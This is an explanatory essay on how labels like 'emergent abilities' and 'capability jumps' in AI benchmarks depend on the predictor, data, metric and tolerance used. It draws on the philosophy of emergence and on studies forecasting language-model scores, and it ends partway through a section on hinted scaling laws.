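# Residually defined constructs in AI evaluation and their dependence on current predictors

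## What it means to define a concept by failed prediction

People who test AI systems often describe a result by how far it departed from what someone expected, using terms such as "emergent abilities", "capability jumps", "unexpected behaviour" and "questions that are hard for AI". Each term covers whatever some prediction missed, but speakers usually don't state the prediction. Such a concept is a residually defined construct. A residual is the observed result minus the result that a stated predictor gave for it, and something counts as an instance of the construct because its residual is large, regardless of its other properties.

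In a hypothetical case, a new language model answers 40% of the questions on a test correctly. Before its release, one forecaster expected 10% and another expected 38%, and both count a score more than 15 points above their forecast as a jump. The first therefore reports a jump in capability, while the second reports an ordinary release, even though they agree on the model's answers and score. A reader told only that there was a "jump" cannot tell how much of it reflects the model and how much reflects the first forecaster's expectation.

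### Where the expected value comes from

The test in this example is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that allows comparison between models. Forecasts of benchmark scores often start from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). For the networks behind most language models, a common estimate is six FLOPs per parameter (an adjustable number inside the network) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs.

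More compute usually buys a lower cross-entropy loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. If p were always one half, the loss would be 0.69; if p were always one quarter, 1.39. A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to such numbers, typically of the form

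L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

where C is training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and A and α come from the fit. With α at 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of the loss above the floor. Extrapolation means reading the curve outside the range of the data behind it, for instance at 10²⁴ FLOPs when the largest model in the fit used 10²³.

A forecaster who has a law for the loss still needs a rule that converts loss, or compute directly, into a percentage of right answers. The two forecasters use different rules. Suppose both know that one earlier model used 10²² FLOPs and scored 2%, and that a later one used 10²³ and scored 10%. The new model used 10²⁴. The first forecaster expects it to score 10%, the same as the 10²³ model. The second expects the odds, which are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, to grow by the same factor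 as before. They rose from 2:98 to 10:90, a factor of about 5.4, so the same increase again gives odds of 49:81, or a score of 38%.

The result would still have been a jump if the first forecaster had accounted for the rise in earlier scores. A straight line through the two earlier scores predicts 18%, which leaves a residual of 22 points. The odds curve also passes exactly through both scores, so a forecaster could not have chosen between the line and the curve using the data available beforehand.

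### The four parts of the definition

In general form, a result y counts as an instance when

|g(y) − f(D)| > t

Here f is the predictor, the rule that supplies the expected value. D is the information set, the data the predictor was allowed to use. The metric g turns the model's raw outputs into a score, and the prediction has to be on the same scale. The tolerance t is the size a residual must exceed for the label to apply. People who speak of jumps usually mean only results above the forecast, and that version of the definition omits the absolute-value bars.

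Changing any one of the four parts can flip the label. The table starts from the first forecaster's set-up and changes one part at a time.

| Change | Expected | Observed | Residual | Tolerance | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 40% | 30 points | 15 points | Jump |
| Predictor: constant growth in the odds | 38% | 40% | 2 points | 15 points | No jump |
| Information set: one more recent model, which scored 30% | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 15 points | No jump |
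| Metric: share of steps correct | 79% | 91% | 12 points | 15 points | No jump |
| Tolerance: 35 points | 10% | 40% | 30 points | 35 points | No jump |

To explain the metric row, suppose that each question takes ten steps, that an answer counts as right only if every step is right, and that the steps succeed independently with equal probability. A model that gets 40% of whole answers right must then get about 91% of steps right, because 0.91^10 is roughly 0.4. For a model at 10%, the figure is 79%. The first forecaster still predicts that the new model will match the last one, and the model's answers are the same, but the gap between prediction and result shrinks from 30 points to 12. However, 15 points on the step scale represent a different amount of improvement from 15 points on the whole-answer scale, so changing the metric tends to change the tolerance too, without anyone saying so.

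The flips also run the other way. At a tolerance of one point, the second forecaster has a jump to report too.

### Residuals that define and residuals that detect

A large residual can still be evidence of something that exists independently of the predictor. By the 1830s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from its calculated path, and in the mid-1840s Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams inferred from the discrepancy that there was an unseen planet, Neptune. The discrepancy largely went away once astronomers included Neptune in the calculation, but the planet remained, with a mass and an orbit that can be described without reference to any forecast.

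AI evaluation has cases like this. If a model scores far above expectation because its training text contained the test questions, the leak is still in the training text after a forecaster learns to allow for it. By contrast, if the first forecaster used the second one's rule, the invented "jump" would no longer refer to anything. This difference is easy to miss because "jump" can also mean that scores rise steeply with compute over some range. That steepness is a property of the score curve on a given metric, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone predicted it.

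Measurement error is the difference between a model's score on a test and the score it would get over an unlimited supply of similar questions. It exists whether or not anyone makes a forecast. For a true success rate p and n independent questions, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n). At 40% on 100 questions, this is about 5 points, so the second forecaster's 2-point residual could easily be noise, but the first forecaster's 30-point residual could not. As the test gets longer, the measurement error shrinks towards zero and the residual approaches the difference between the model's true score and the forecast. The tolerance should at least exceed the noise, but beyond that minimum its value is a choice.

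### Emergence and the theories of the day

Long before language models existed, philosophers debated a concept of this kind, emergence, in relation to chemistry, life and mind. In its classic form, stated carefully in C. D. Broad's *The mind and its place in nature* (1925), the claim was that the characteristic properties of some wholes cannot, "even in theory", be deduced from the most complete knowledge of their components in isolation or in other wholes. Broad's example was silver chloride. As far as anyone then knew, no study of silver, chlorine or their other compounds would reveal its properties, so a chemist had to examine a sample. He contrasted it with a clock, because someone who had never seen one could work out its behaviour from the arrangement of its parts and the general laws of mechanics.

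To distinguish this claim from one about human ignorance, Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" that could see atoms directly and calculate without limit. If chemistry is emergent, even the archangel could not predict the properties of silver chloride.

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, two philosophers of science, argued in 1948 that to call something emergent is to describe the limits of present knowledge, and that the label can lapse when a better theory arrives. On their analysis, one can say whether a property is emergent only after specifying what counts as a part, which attributes of the parts are admissible, and which theory is used. For example, one can add up the volume of a brick wall from its bricks, but not from its molecules. If the admissible attributes of hydrogen include forming a transparent liquid when it combines with oxygen, the liquidity of water follows trivially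 and nothing is emergent. And when copper and zinc, joined by a wire, stand in sulphuric acid, the current that flows is predictable only under a theory that includes laws about batteries. A property is emergent, relative to these three choices, if the theory does not allow one to deduce it from those attributes of those parts.

The correspondence with the four-part form is close. The theory is the predictor, and the parts with their admissible attributes are the information set. The property in question partly serves as a metric, since it determines how one describes the outcome. Tolerance has no counterpart, because a deduction either succeeds or fails.

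Hempel and Oppenheim also argued that the first instance of a new kind can sometimes be predicted. Their example was germanium, which chemists discovered in 1886. Mendeleev had described the element and several of its properties in 1871, based on regularities among the known elements.

Paul Henle had reached a similar view a few years earlier. In *The status of emergence* he tied emergence to the simplest theory that covers everything observed so far, and concluded that emergence "has to do with our knowledge only". His version is closer to what AI forecasters do, since they usually fit a simple curve to earlier models and check whether the next one lies on it, rather than reasoning from a model's parts to the whole.

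The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence* gives the standard reply that relativity to current theories may undermine weaker notions of emergence but not Broad's, which concerns what is impossible in principle. The reply is logically sound, but Broad's concept is hard to apply because nobody can check what his hypothetical archangel could predict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* attributes the difficulty to Broad's use of a test of knowledge for a condition that he meant to hold of the world. Broad himself conceded that apparent emergence among physical processes might always be due to imperfect knowledge of microscopic structure or to poor mathematics. Developments in chemistry soon supported this concession. From the late 1920s, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quantum mechanics explained chemical bonding and ended claims of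 emergence there.

Emmeche, Køppe and Stjernfelt (1997) argue in *Explaining Emergence* that whoever declares something unexplainable in principle risks being overtaken by later science. They cite the physiologist Johannes Müller, who in the 1830s thought the nervous impulse was immensely fast and that humans could never measure its speed. Hermann von Helmholtz later measured it at 30 metres per second.

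This kind of progress could not overturn one of Broad's examples. He argued that even if chemistry were entirely mechanical, the archangel could deduce everything about ammonia except how it smells. Whether he was right is a question about conscious experience and has little bearing on test scores. Anyone with a model's weights and the test questions can get the score by running the model, so a benchmark result is not underivable in Broad's sense.

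Bedau (1997) takes a third position in *Weak Emergence*, calling a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the system's small-scale rules and external conditions, "but only by simulation". He illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only with two or three living neighbours. One five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, grows wildly, throwing off debris and small travelling shapes. As far as anyone knew, the only way to find out whether it grows for ever was to play the game step by step, and it settles down after 1,103 steps.

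Bedau insists that weak emergence does not depend on the current state of knowledge, since even a vastly faster calculator would have to go through the steps. He admits that there is generally no proof that no shortcut exists, and he relies on empirical support for particular claims. If someone found a shortcut for the R pentomino, it would turn out never to have been weakly emergent on Bedau's account, whereas for Hempel and Oppenheim, a new theory of batteries ends an emergence that was real relative to the old theory. According to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Wilson objected in 2013 that Bedau's notion makes sense only as a claim about knowledge. Some later definitions explicitly make emergence relative to a computationally bounded observer.

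Even on Bedau's own reading, weak emergence does not distinguish the unexpected scores that people call "jumps" from expected ones. He regards it as the rule in complex systems, and a score of 40% is presumably equally hard to derive without running the model whether a forecaster expected 38% or 10%. Weak emergence can also remain when forecasts are good. Someone who watches many random starting grids can learn how often they produce gliders, the small travelling shapes, and still be unable to derive what most particular grids will do.

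The word "prediction" causes some of the confusion. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a physicist's survey, distinguishes three senses: deducing a property of the whole from its parts, announcing a phenomenon before anyone has observed it, and computing the future of a chaotic system. A phenomenon can be predictable in one sense but not in another. Physicists knew the laws governing the constituents of most new states of matter but still failed to foresee those states, and the theory of superconductivity came after the experiments and drew on them. McKenzie defines emergence by novelty, where the whole has a property its parts lack, and treats surprise as subjective because it varies from person to person. Forecasts of benchmark scores are predictions in the second sense. The 2022 definition of emergent abilities also uses this sense, since it covers abilities that are absent in smaller models,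 present in larger ones, and not predicted by simple extrapolation from the smaller models.

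## Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) review results from several families of language models. They define an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so, they argue, nobody can predict such abilities just by extrapolating from the smaller models.

The word "thus" joins two different claims. The first, that an ability is absent in small models and present in large ones, depends on the scores, the metric and the rule for what counts as absent. The second, that the ability is unpredictable, also depends on the forecaster's method and data. It follows from the first only if the forecaster sees only the small models' flat scores and assumes that scores will stay flat as models grow.

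In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak gives the analogy of an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jumps grows steadily, but the share of successful attempts stays near zero for a long time and then climbs fast. A coach who recorded only hits and misses would have no warning of the first success, while a coach who measured the height of every jump could roughly predict when it would come. Under either measure, the athlete can't clear the hurdle at the start and can by the end.

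### The cases from 2022

The best-known example is arithmetic. BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks for language models, includes a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Wei and colleagues plot the results of GPT-3, OpenAI's model family from 2020, when each prompt starts with a couple of solved examples. The score stays close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rises sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, in the version with 13 billion parameters. The score of LaMDA, a Google model family, rises sharply at 10²³ FLOPs and 68 billion parameters, which is about five times the compute for GPT-3.

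Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, trained with 3 × 10²³ FLOPs, and the largest Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained with almost 6 × 10²³, did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was responsible, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, built without that change, was still at chance with 62 billion parameters but scored above chance with 540 billion and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. This is one of the few cases on the list where people who had studied the earlier scores recorded an expectation, and their expectation was wrong.

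Other abilities listed in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" are harder to attribute to scale alone. One is performance on TruthfulQA, whose questions were chosen to be ones GPT-3 would get wrong. The paper also reports that two co-authors sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand into emergent and non-emergent. Their classification depended on how close to random a score had to be to count as "near-random", which the paper acknowledges is a matter of judgement.

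Wei and colleagues also recognized that the metric might produce some of the jumps. Exact match gives credit only if the whole answer is identical to the correct one, and they warn that on long answers it "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". They considered this explanation incomplete because many multiple-choice tasks show jumps too, although they don't require a long answer. It also doesn't explain why the intermediate steps in multi-step problems become better than chance.

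They took six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores jump and plotted the cross-entropy loss on the right answers beside the scores. Below about 10²² FLOPs, the loss improved on all six tasks while the scores hardly moved, so the small models were getting better in a way that the scores did not measure. However, they could not use the loss to predict where the scores would jump. On the three tasks with written answers, the loss curve had an "elbow" at the same point as the jump in scores, and on three such tasks the jump also remained under metrics that give partial credit.

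### How a smooth loss becomes a sudden score

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the caveat about exact match into a general explanation. Suppose that within a model family the loss on each token falls as a power of the number of parameters N:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

Here c is a constant and α is negative, so the loss shrinks as N grows. Since the loss is −ln p, the chance of getting one token right is

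p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

Now let the correct answer be L tokens long. If the tokens succeed independently and with equal probability, the chance that all of them are right is

exact match ≈ p^L

Token edit distance is a more forgiving metric. It is the number of tokens one has to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If the model's only mistakes are wrong tokens in the right places, the expected distance is

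edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

The table works both out for answers of five tokens.

| p, chance per token | Loss per token | Exact match | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.24% | 3.5 tokens |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 3.1% | 2.5 tokens |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 33% | 1.0 token |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 59% | 0.5 tokens |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 77% | 0.25 tokens |

When p rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the model gets one more token right per answer, and exact match rises by less than three percentage points. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the model gets another 1.5 tokens right, and exact match rises by almost thirty percentage points.

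At the accuracy in the top row, a model will usually get no correct answers on a test of 100 questions. The expected number correct is 0.24, and the chance of getting none is (1 − 0.00243)^100, or about 78%. The model then scores 0%, the same as a model that cannot add at all. A 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer would require about 1,230 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues attribute apparent emergence partly to the small number of large models, along with the metric and the short tests. In their formula, p^L equals exp(−L(N/c)^α), so making the answer longer has the same effect as making c larger. If exact match is plotted against the logarithm of N, the curve for a five-token answer has the same shape as the curve for a one-token answer but sits further to the right. With α at −0.3, the model needs about 214 times as many parameters to reach the same score. A longer answer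 therefore shifts the flat stretch into the range of sizes that people actually test without making the rise steeper, and the gaps between models make the rise look abrupt. The four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered in March 2023 had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. If the 6.7-billion model had p = 0.5, then at the same α the largest would have p = 0.77, and exact match on a five-token answer would go from 3% to 27% with no model in between.

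Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the independence assumption is false, but they keep it because the resulting curves look like the published ones. The inaccuracy matters more for forecasting. With five-token answers, a model that gets half of its answers entirely right and every token of the other half wrong has p = 0.5 and an exact-match score of 50%, while the formula gives 3%. At p = 0.9, the true score can lie anywhere between 50% and 90%, depending on whether the errors are spread out or bunched together. To turn p into a score, a forecaster has to know how errors cluster and whether this changes as models grow.

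On multiple-choice questions, the mechanism is a threshold. BIG-Bench's multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability, and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are two options, and a smaller model gives the correct one a probability of 0.45 while a larger model gives it 0.55. The grade goes from 0 to 1, but the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, only improves from 0.30 to 0.20. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, generalizes this by showing that a hidden score that grows as a·log s + b with scale s yields a jump from 0 to 1 when one reports only whether it exceeds a cutoff. But a benchmark averages over many questions, so its overall score jumps only if a good share of them cross the cutoff at about the same model size.

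### Rescoring GPT-3 and BIG-Bench

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version further trained to follow instructions. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump with model size. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the improvement became gradual, so only the metric can account for the difference.

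"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also kept exact-match scoring and generated more test questions. With the larger test set, every model in the GPT-3 family scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, in line with p^L, where p is the probability of getting a single token right and L is the number of tokens in the answer.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) find neither result convincing in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. They doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic. A model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487, where the correct sum is 9724, has only one digit wrong but misses by 7,000. They also observe that the plot with the additional questions has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% looks gentle. The rise is indeed as steep as before, but the additional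 questions make it easier to predict, because a forecaster can extrapolate from two small models' scores if they are 0.1% and 1%, but not if both are zero.

For a broader count the critics turned to BIG-Bench, whose creators had proposed a formula for detecting breakthroughs. Schaeffer and colleagues call it the emergence score. For results y₁ to y_n from models in order of size, it is

score = ± (max y − min y) / √median[(yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²]

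The sign is positive if the model with the best result is larger than the model with the worst. The denominator is the size of a typical step in results between neighbouring models, so the score is high when one step accounts for most of the improvement. Berti and colleagues give the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, the typical step is 10, and the emergence score is 85/10, or 8.5.

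At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence by this score for any pairing of a task with a model family. The researchers also examined a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, had annotated by hand. Those abilities appeared under 4 of the 39 metrics, and over 92% of them appeared under either multiple-choice grade or exact string match.

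These numbers are less decisive than they look. According to Berti and colleagues, the critics counted a case as emergent only if it scored above 100, though scores from 20 to 100 might reasonably qualify too. A single cutoff is also awkward because a perfectly even climb through n + 1 models scores n, so the same score means something different for a family of four models than for a family of twelve. How strong the 92% is as evidence depends on how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. If most of them do, most of the jumps would appear under those metrics even if the choice of metric made no difference. Researchers can compute an emergence score only once they have the whole curve, and the score measures how uneven the climb was, so someone could still have predicted a jump that scores high.

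The LaMDA results are more direct evidence because BIG-Bench had published that model family's outputs. The Brier score did not jump on the tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice grade did. However, Berti and colleagues count only three tasks in this comparison, and they see no jump on the Swahili proverbs task even under the original metric.

Schaeffer and colleagues also warn about chance findings. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, around 40 metrics and around 10 model families, which makes some 88,000 combinations, though they put the number at about a million. Among so many curves, a few would probably look like breakthroughs even if all the variation were noise.

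Finally, they deliberately produced emergence in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of abrupt abilities. They trained small autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and then rebuild it, and found that the squared error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead measured the share of pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff, an ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Transformers that classify handwritten characters improved steadily when scored on single images but abruptly when scored on getting a whole series right, and a convolutional network that reads handwritten digits did the same. These results show that a metric can create the appearance of emergence by itself. Only the rescored language results can settle whether it did so in language models.

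### When the exact answer is what matters

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. Partial credit for 37 would be of little use, and any rule for assigning it would be arbitrary. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* explains the critics' side with a similar sum, 100 + 278, for which 376 seems a much better answer than −9.34. Although 376 is useless to someone checking an invoice, it can be informative to someone trying to predict how the next model will do.

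Wei's reply gives a reason for choosing one metric over another, but whether an ability counts as emergent still depends on the metric. Anyone who accepts that reason still has to explain a jump in a quantity that matters to users.

Wei also says that a smooth substitute would be very significant if it allowed people to predict exact match, but he had seen no substantial evidence of that. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, agree that smooth substitutes reveal too little about the target. They therefore kept the strict pass-or-fail criterion and increased the resolution by letting a model try a problem up to 100,000 times and counting the attempts it needed. Small models that would score zero on a normal test passed at rates of around 1 in 100,000, and the rate rose steadily with size. On this evidence, at least some of the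 zeros occurred because the test included too few attempts, and removing them did not require a more forgiving metric.

Replacing accuracy with a continuous metric is sometimes not enough to make results predictable. The three critics found this a year later, with other researchers, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). They used five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, and calculated for each question how closely the result tracked training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. When they rescaled the probabilities so that the available options added up to one, that share fell to 40%. It did not recover with the Brier score, and it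 fell further with accuracy.

Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict from the loss on correct answers alone because it also depends on how much probability the model gives to the wrong options. As a model grows, it may give more probability to both the correct answer and one of the incorrect ones. The 2022 paper already contained a sign of this. On LaMDA's three multiple-choice tasks, the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together up to a certain model size, and accuracy rose substantially once they separated.

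### Jumps under continuous metrics

The derivation assumes that loss falls smoothly, but on some tasks it apparently doesn't. Wei points to the BIG-Bench task of transliterating from the International Phonetic Alphabet, on which LaMDA's cross-entropy loss has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. The derivation therefore can't attribute that break to the choice of metric.

Later studies also found jumps under continuous metrics. In 2024, Du and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. Berti and colleagues report that Du's team found jumps on two broad knowledge tests when they used the Brier score and the probability of the correct choice. Snell and colleagues found that emergence persists under a continuous metric on one of these tests, MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports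 sharp rises in the probability of the correct token, both during training and across model sizes.

Chance in training may account for part of this. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers at each of several sizes, varying only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results split into two clusters, one for models that could do it and one for those that mostly failed. Researchers usually train one model per size, so the curve of performance against size may look smooth or discontinuous depending on which cluster each model falls into. The average over all seeds and the proportion of successful runs both rose much more gradually.

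Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact match was creating the clusters. They replaced it with a continuous metric, the highest loss on any single token of the answer, and the clusters remained. They also tested a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, by resetting its last layers and continuing its training with 80 different seeds on a mixture that contained 10% MMLU questions. The runs again formed two clusters. One scored near 0% because it never learned the answer format, and the other scored at or above 25%, the level of guessing. The runs also split into two groups when measured by loss.

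Near the critical size, a good forecast would therefore give the odds of each outcome. Even someone who knew the exact distribution of outcomes could not say which cluster the next training run would land in, so a single-number forecast would often miss badly. Under a definition that compares one result with one expected value, the successful run is a surprise even if the forecast odds were accurate.

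Recent surveys accept the criticism in part. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of interpretability research, concludes that the metric explains some reported cases but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in the models' internal representations. It leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism. Berti and colleagues are more critical of the mirage thesis and say that the claimed abilities did not disappear. They also discuss contrary evidence from Sun and Wang, whose 2025 analysis of two snapshots of a public leaderboard, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, found no sharp transition on any of its twelve benchmarks. However, such a pool mixes many model families, and if each has its own threshold, as GPT-3 and LaMDA did in arithmetic, the average will be smooth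 even when every family's performance jumps. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the metric as the first thing to check about any claim of emergence, and considers a claim stronger if it also holds across different prompts and subsets of the data and has a mechanism behind it.

### The data and the predictor

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the label "emergent" can depend on the metric, g, while the outputs stay fixed. They expressly leave open whether language models can have emergent abilities. They call a curve predictable when it runs smoothly through points they already have, and they did not forecast the score of any untested model. The computer scientist Tianshi Li objected in Quanta Magazine that the paper doesn't explain how to tell in advance which metrics will show a jump or when, and that the abilities therefore remain unpredictable in that sense.

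Whether an ability counts as emergent also depends on the information set D, as examples from the 2022 paper show. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion performed at about chance, but PaLM did better with 62 billion parameters, using slightly less compute than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. A forecaster whose data ended with GPT-3 and LaMDA would have called these abilities absent at that scale. Training models to follow written instructions at first seemed to help only at 68 billion parameters or more, but other researchers soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion, and InstructGPT reached it with 1.3 billion. "Smaller models" in the definition therefore means those trained so far, with the methods of the time. The requirement that smaller models lack the ability is also too easy to meet, because a model with two parameters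 can do nothing. Wei relays the linguist Tal Linzen's suggestion that the definition should name a size.

Wei also grants that the curve might turn out to be smooth if researchers trained models at every size in between, but says that extrapolating from its flat part would still not reveal the coming rise. That is true of a forecaster who simply extends the flat part, but other predictors f do better with the same scores.

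GPT-3's results on three-digit addition, which Ganguli and colleagues discussed in 2022 and Berti and colleagues quote, can be used to compare forecasts from different predictors. The model with 6.7 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion model 8% and the 175-billion model 80%. Suppose a forecaster has seen only the two smaller models. The forecast for the largest is 8% if the forecaster expects no further progress, and about 35% if they extend a straight line against the logarithm of size. The critics' formula implies that −ln(exact match) falls as a power of N, and the length of the answer cancels out. With the power fitted to the two smaller models, the forecast is 79%.

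So the residual is 72 points, 45 points or 1 point depending on the predictor, although all three use exact match and the same two scores. The fitted power is about −0.9. At −0.05, a value more typical of loss on ordinary text, exact match would have risen only from 8% to 11%. The strict metric alone cannot explain the jump, and the models' ability to predict individual digits must have improved very quickly with size.

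The 79% forecast was calculated in hindsight and depends heavily on the smallest score, 1%. If that score is rounded, the actual value could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, which would put the forecast anywhere from 87% to 71%. The straight line fits the two smaller models' scores just as well.

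## Forecasting the same abilities with better predictors

The three forecasts of GPT-3's addition score came from different curves through the same two earlier scores. A forecaster can also keep the metric and collect more information about the small models. The extra information matters most when the small models all score about zero, because almost any curve fits those scores.

Suppose that two models, trained with 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOPs, both score zero on a test of 256 questions. A forecaster assumes that the odds of a right answer grow by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in compute. If the true scores are 0.01% and 0.02%, the odds double each time, and a model trained with 10²³ FLOPs will score 0.08%. If they are 0.0001% and 0.02%, the odds grow 200-fold each time, and the 10²³ model will score 89%. In both cases there is a better than 90% chance that both small models get every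 question wrong, so the forecaster can't tell from their zero scores which case is true.

### Earlier ways to learn from weak models

The most direct remedy is to measure the tiny scores, which Hu and colleagues did by letting models try each problem up to 100,000 times. They then fitted a law in which −ln(pass rate) falls as a power of model size, using models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters, and forecast the pass rates of a model with 2.4 billion. Their best case was HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where the forecast was 5.987% and the result 5.990%. On Emoji Movie, a BIG-Bench task that people often cite as emergent, the forecast was 0.31% and the result 0.26%, so the forecast was about a fifth too high. The target model was also only 1.6 times as large as the largest model in the fit.

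Some residuals remained after the extra sampling. Hu and colleagues tested models on eight tasks that require picking up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, the pass rate grew faster than the law predicts, which they call "accelerated emergence". On the other three, the smallest models failed even after 100,000 attempts. The team also proved that if success at each step of a multi-step task follows the law, success at the whole task grows more slowly than the law predicts, so multi-step reasoning can't explain the five fast cases. Two competing mechanisms inside a model could produce such curves, but the researchers only fitted this explanation to results they already had.

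In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replaced model size and compute with pretraining loss, the average loss on the text a model learns from, as the predictor of test scores. They trained more than 30 models on the same mix of text. Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores on twelve tests, so a single curve for each test fit all the models. With loss as the predictor, it is no longer surprising when a small model trained on more text beats a larger one, as LLaMA-13B beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU.

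Scores still have a flat stretch when plotted against loss. On MMLU, a similar Chinese exam and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues therefore redefined an ability as emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. A forecaster whose best model has a loss of 2.3 still can't tell from the scores where the threshold is. The figure of 2.2 is also specific to one body of text and one tokenizer, so it does not carry over directly to another developer's models.

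Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to estimate such a threshold before any model reached it. Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples of one task. It makes scores start to rise at a higher loss, that is, in weaker models, and more examples strengthen the effect. The researchers fine-tuned models of 3 billion parameters on different numbers of examples, D, and fitted the loss E at which scores leave the floor:

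E(D) = k·(log D)^α + c

They then read the curve at the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains. On all four tests, the estimate fell within 0.1 of the true threshold, the margin they counted as a success. They also checked how early the forecast worked by leaving out their better models. They could make it with about a quarter of the compute needed to cross the threshold on MMLU and GSM8K, and about half on the other two tests.

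This method forecasts when scores will start to rise but gives little information about how high they will go. The researchers also applied it to APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.16%. They estimated that Llama 2 scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion), but had no larger Llama 2 model to test this on.

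Forecasts can also use data from other people's models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected standard benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families. A single weighted average of the scores accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three such averages for about 97%. Within a family, the main average rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, but some families reach a higher average than others with the same compute. Scores on a harder task are an S-shaped function of these averages.

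A single model family usually has three to five sizes, too few to show the shape of a steep rise. Using dozens of models, Ruan and colleagues found that several supposedly emergent abilities follow a smooth curve, which they could fit using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent on tasks with many steps, using models weaker than GPT-3.5. However, the forecast requires the new model's scores on easier benchmarks. Before the model is trained, those scores must themselves be predicted from compute, which adds another source of error.

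Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2024 that forecasting performance on multiple-choice tests also requires the probability that a model puts on the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and the likeliest wrong one 0.01, while a larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The loss on the right option falls from 3.9 to 3.2, but the larger model gets the question wrong.

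### Giving small models hints

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the test easier by degrees until even weak models score above zero. They index the help by a hint level, H. At H = 0 a model takes the original test, and as H rises it gets more assistance.

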